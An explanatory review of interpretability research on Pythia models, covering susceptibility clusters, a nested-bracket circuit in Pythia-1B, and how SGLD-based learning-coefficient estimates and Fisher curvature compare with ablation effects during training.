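Gordon and colleagues measured the susceptibilities of every attention head in Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. To find groups of tokens without judging a UMAP map by eye, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the space of susceptibilities, then searched for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If 50 of a group's 1,000 link ends lead outside, its conductance is 0.05.

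The search produced 510 interpretable clusters. Some clusters separate different uses of the same character. A full stop inside a decimal number belongs to a different cluster from one that ends a statement after a variable, and an asterisk that means multiplication is separate from one that marks emphasis in Markdown. Other clusters group different tokens with a similar function, such as "thus" and "therefore".

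About half the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These autoencoders were trained on activations from Pythia-70M, so the matching patterns appear in two models and with two methods. The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

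These results suggest that susceptibilities distinguish far more patterns than the eight categories used for the 3-million-parameter model, although many clusters contain only one token, such as the exponent 2 in algebra, and almost any method that groups tokens would find those. A matching feature doesn't identify the heads that produce a pattern or confirm that removing them would affect it. The clusters describe a trained model, so they don't show when the corresponding circuits formed.

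### A bracket circuit found without geometry

Ji and colleagues chose a task with a known algorithm so they could check a circuit step by step. They used correctly nested strings of four kinds of bracket, at most 16 levels deep. Whenever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the kind that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A simple program can do this with a stack, a list to which it adds an entry at each opening bracket and from which it removes the latest entry at each closing one. The nesting depth, the bracket on top of the stack and the distance back to that bracket have exact values at every position.

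Pythia-1B has learned this skill only partly. At the final checkpoint, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. In 77% of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which would also have been legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. To find the circuit, the team first set each component's output to zero. They then started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Attention patterns, path patching and probes (linear models that try to read a quantity from the residual stream) suggested what each component does. The resulting circuit has 26 components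 in five stages:

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs in layers 1 to 5; heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
| Read which kind of bracket is needed | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Turn that into a closing bracket | MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

The team checked these roles on new strings. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that encodes the stack, and removed it from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the stack subspace matters for this task.

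The description doesn't fully explain the model's preference for the correct bracket, though. When the team kept only the parts of the components' outputs that encode the token, the stack, the position and the answer, the model retained about 76% of that preference.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Before comparing this circuit with the geometry of the loss, Ji and colleagues checked whether the usual sampler stays near the checkpoint. They ran SGLD at four checkpoints, on each of five components and on the whole model, with two chains per combination, or 48 chains per setting. A chain passed if its final weights largely preserved the model's predictions, both on closing brackets and on all tokens.

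| Setting | Median movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains that passed | Final whole-model loss on closing brackets (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| Weak localization, $n\beta=1.77$ | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, $n\beta=636$, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, $n\beta=636$, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, step size 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

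The middle two settings follow the public devinterp library. (The losses are for the final checkpoint, and the one with weak localization is an average over the draws.)

The noise causes most of the movement. If the pull towards the checkpoint is weak, $t$ steps of size $\epsilon$ move each weight by a typical distance of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon\,t}.$$

For 160 steps of size 0.00001, this is 0.04, about three times the typical weight in the components tested. The gradient term was much smaller than the noise at each step.

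Stronger localization can hold a chain near the checkpoint, but keeping it within about 5% of the typical weight size requires a γ of around 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient has almost no influence, so the chain samples the bell-shaped prior around the checkpoint instead of a posterior that depends on the data. Ji and colleagues conclude that the researcher has to limit the draws explicitly, because no setting of the chain will do it.

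With the library's settings and the smaller step size, the model's loss on closing brackets fell below its starting value, because the gradient steps trained the model on the sampler's batch of bracket strings. Most of the LLC estimates were therefore negative. The narrow task may be part of the cause, since Pythia's checkpoints are far from a minimum of the loss on bracket strings. Estimates on the Pile have this problem to a lesser degree.

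The large movements are harder to dismiss, because draws in earlier studies also made the predictions worse. In the 3-million-parameter model, draws for a single head could raise the loss by about 1 nat, whereas Ji and colleagues allow a change of only 0.1 nats. In the compression study, which also used $n\beta=30$, an estimate of 200 would mean that the loss rose by 6.7 nats on average, which is most of the difference between a trained model and uniform guessing.

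The curves for single heads still separated the induction heads from the multigram heads in new training runs, so this doesn't make the earlier results wrong. The measurement can be useful even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. But the damage from such large weight changes need not reflect the shape of the loss near the checkpoint. The same caution applies to susceptibilities, which depend on draws from the same kind of sampler.

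A whole-model LLC curve can also be little more than the loss curve upside down, as in stage LM4 of the small model. In Pythia-1B with weak localization, the LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the model's loss over all 154 checkpoints. Assuming a constant loss for the draws explained 92% of the variation in the estimate, but only 49% from step 2,000 onwards, so the LLC curve did contain other information later in training. The estimates for single components were much less closely tied to the model's loss.

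### Draws that preserve the predictions

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues dropped SGLD. They moved one component at a time in 128 random directions, forwards and backwards, and measured distance relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. A draw counted only if it met four conditions:

- the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions was at most 0.02 nats;
- the loss changed by at most 0.1 nats;
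- accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points;
- no matrix moved by more than half its typical weight size.

The first three conditions also had to hold at a half and a quarter of the distance. The team then weighted each draw according to its divergence, to imitate sampling from the localized posterior.

They split the result into two parts. Let $K$ be the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, and $r$ the typical size of the change to each weight. Averaging over random directions cancels the odd powers of $r$, which leaves

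$$\langle K\rangle\approx A\,r^2+B\,r^4.$$

The Fisher part, $A$, is half the trace of the Fisher information. The quartic coefficient, $B$, measures how much faster or slower the divergence grows than a parabola would. Comparing two distances isolates it:

$$B\approx\frac{\langle K\rangle_r-4\,\langle K\rangle_{r/2}}{\tfrac34\,r^4}.$$

For a single weight with $K(u)=\tfrac12u^2+u^4$, the average is 0.0053 at $r=0.1$ and 0.00126875 at $r=0.05$. Subtracting four times the second value, 0.005075, from the first leaves 0.000225. Dividing this by 0.000075 gives $B=3$, which is correct because the average of $z^4$ for a standard normal variable is 3.

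The quartic part was tiny in Pythia-1B. It changed the average divergence by a median of 0.65% when the weights moved by 10% of their typical size, and by a median of 2.5% when they moved by 20%. At 20%, however, about half the combinations of component and checkpoint had at least one draw outside the permitted region. The LLC estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the Fisher information as long as the predictions stay nearly the same.

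This is awkward for the LLC because its main theoretical advantage is capturing degeneracy beyond curvature. Draws close enough to the original model to preserve its predictions showed almost no such degeneracy. Draws further away reflected more than curvature, but those models behaved very differently from the original. The true λ could still differ from any count of curved directions, because it concerns the limit of vanishing loss, which these experiments don't reach.

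### From a trace to a count

Because the quadratic part dominates, Ji and colleagues could compute that part for any sampler setting without sampling weights. They estimated the Fisher curvatures of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints and put them into the quadratic formula. The result depends on $n\beta$ and γ only through their ratio, with γ expressed in the same relative units as the distances.

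At ratios below about 10, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. As the ratio rises, the contributions from the steepest directions reach their limit of 1/2 each, and the estimate becomes more like a count of constrained directions. At a ratio of one million, the estimate is about 4% of what it would be if it were still proportional to the trace.

The count kept growing as the ratio increased, whereas it would eventually have leveled off if each component had a definite number of constrained directions. In the upper part of the range, each tenfold increase in the ratio multiplied the count by about four, because the curvatures were spread continuously from large to very small. So Pythia-1B has no obvious cutoff between constrained and free directions, and the estimate depends on where the researcher puts one. Components or checkpoints can still be compared at a fixed ratio.

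### Geometry and ablation through training

The team then asked whether a component's geometry changes when its importance does. They ablated every component at every checkpoint and measured how much the predictions changed. For each component, they computed the rank correlation between changes in this effect from one checkpoint to the next and changes in each geometric measure, controlling for changes in loss, weight size and training step. For the last two measures in the table, they also controlled for the Fisher trace.

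The gain Fisher is the curvature of the divergence with respect to scaling a component's output. The table gives median correlations. The second column uses the median ablation effect across all components instead of the component's own, to show how much of the match is a trend shared by the whole model.

| Measure | Own ablation effect | Model-wide median effect | 26 circuit components, own effect | 118 other components, own effect |
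|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count at a ratio of one million | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The main result is for the Fisher trace, whose correlation with the ablation effect was 0.51 and was positive for 97% of the components. The result was nearly the same when a subset of 33 components was tested on new bracket strings. But the model-wide trend predicts a component's ablation effect almost as well as the component's own history does, and pairing a component with a different one chosen at random still gave a correlation of 0.26. The trace does contain some information about individual components, since for 82% of them it matched their own ablation effect better than it typically matched another component's. It is still of little use for finding when a particular head becomes important.

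Part of the reason is that a component's Fisher trace also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its trace. Earlier layers, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, the traces rose mainly because the inputs had changed, while changes to the components' own weights alone would have lowered them. The LLC curves for single heads in the small model could be ambiguous in the same way, because freezing the other weights while sampling does not remove the effects of changes to those weights since the previous checkpoint.

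The count is more specific to each component, but it barely tracks ablation effects in the circuit itself, where the median correlation is 0.09. The gap appears within both heads and MLPs, so a difference between the two groups doesn't explain it. According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the task already constrains. The trace rises as those directions become steeper, but the count doesn't, because it already includes them. If this is right, a count of constrained directions could miss much of a circuit's growth after it has formed. That would be a serious limitation for the LLC, since the count is the part of the estimate that most resembles λ.

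The gain Fisher looks far better, but its success was predictable because reducing a component's output by a few per cent is a weak version of the ablation used for comparison, which reduces it by 100%. The measure covers only one of the roughly two million directions available to a head. Its correlation of 0.97 shows that small reductions in output predict the effect of complete removal, which is useful and not guaranteed in a nonlinear network. It provides little evidence about whether learning coefficients can identify circuits.

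### The sampler that strays and the distance to a bracket

Ji and colleagues also ran weakly localized SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, to compare its estimates with how the network's representation of a task variable developed. The variable they chose was the distance back to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A probe on layer 2 recovered almost none of this distance at the start of training ($R^2$ of 0.03), but recovered it fairly well by the end (0.68). Nesting depth would have been a poor choice, because a probe could already recover it from the untrained network.

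The SGLD estimates had a median correlation of 0.46 with the accuracy of this probe, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. None of the local measures tracked the probe's accuracy. The quartic coefficient, however, correlated with the SGLD estimates at 0.50, which suggests that the SGLD estimates reflect how the loss departs from a parabola at larger distances.

The unconfined sampler's match with the probe doesn't establish that it detects a circuit variable the careful measurements miss. Every component was compared with the same layer 2 probe, but 117 of the 144 components are in later layers, so they can't affect what the probe reads. A median over all 144 therefore can't show which components compute the distance. The changes from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the match reflects slow trends rather than the timing of individual changes.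 Weight size could account for part of such a trend, since the same noise disrupts a component more when its weights are small. Allowing for weight size reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.46.

### Redundant heads in the first layer

Measuring components one at a time can miss their combined importance, as with the eight heads in layer 0. Removing any one of them has a small effect because the others can perform much of the same function, but removing all eight does far more damage than the sum of the individual effects.

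Changes in the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together. The summed traces therefore did not track changes in the heads' joint importance.

Varying all eight heads at once gave an LLC estimate of 3.90, which is 5.8% below the 4.14 obtained by adding the separate estimates. The quadratic formula predicts a lower joint estimate when parts share constraints, and the difference was larger than the sampling error. It is still small given how strongly the ablations show redundancy.

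The team also looked for interactions in 43 pairs of circuit components, 28 of them among these eight heads. They measured how changing the size of one component's output alters the model's response to a change in the other's, excluding what the Fisher information already explains. This interaction correlated weakly with the extra effect of removing both components, with median correlations of about 0.14 to 0.18 over four batches, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The geometry seems to contain some information about how components cooperate, but the correlations are too weak to replace ablating the pair.

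### Rankings that depend on the text and the units

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by LLC estimate and by ablation effect. On bracket strings, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. At these settings, the LLC estimate gave almost the same ranking as a Fisher trace (rank correlation 0.997), so its agreement with ablation comes from curvature.

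On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation effects fell to 0.16, and among heads alone it was −0.18. This test had only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the team had not identified a circuit for natural text. These differences might explain some of the drop. Still, this is the weakest result in the paper, and a method meant for monitoring language models should work on ordinary text.

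The result also depends on how the sampler scales its changes to the weights. When the team gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, instead of scaling the noise to each matrix, the correlation rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. This control also changed the overall size of the noise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching from relative to absolute noise. But λ as defined would be the same in either case, so the large difference confirms that the estimate is measuring something other than λ.

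The choice of units can reverse a trend during training. The Fisher part for the MLP in layer 2 falls from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end if the changes are scaled to the weights' final size, but rises from 0.13 to 0.51 if they are scaled to the weights' size at each checkpoint. Ji and colleagues prefer the fixed scale, so that a given distance means the same change to the weights throughout training. That is sensible, but whether this MLP appears to become more or less constrained still depends on the scale.

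### Circuits still to test

The evidence comes from one training run of one model, Pythia-1B, and one synthetic task, nested brackets. The repetition with new strings covered 33 components of the same network, so it tests the measurements but not whether another network would give the same result. The work is also a recent preprint.

The task makes it hard to test timing because Pythia-1B acquires the bracket skill gradually and never masters it, which leaves no sharp change in skill to compare with changes in the geometry. The team assigned roles to components in the trained model, then tracked those components at earlier checkpoints. Ablation measures how much each component mattered at a checkpoint, but not whether it had the same role then. In the small language model, head 0:7 moved from completing words to helping with brackets, so roles assigned at the end of training could easily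 be wrong for earlier checkpoints.

An induction circuit would make a better test, because it forms faster and researchers have independent scores for both types of head. Ji and colleagues did not examine one. Their measurements could be repeated on the same checkpoints with text that contains repeated sequences, though using the 3-million-parameter model would take even less compute. Running the confined draws on its sixteen heads would show whether the induction heads' distinctive curves remain when the sampler has to preserve the model's predictions.
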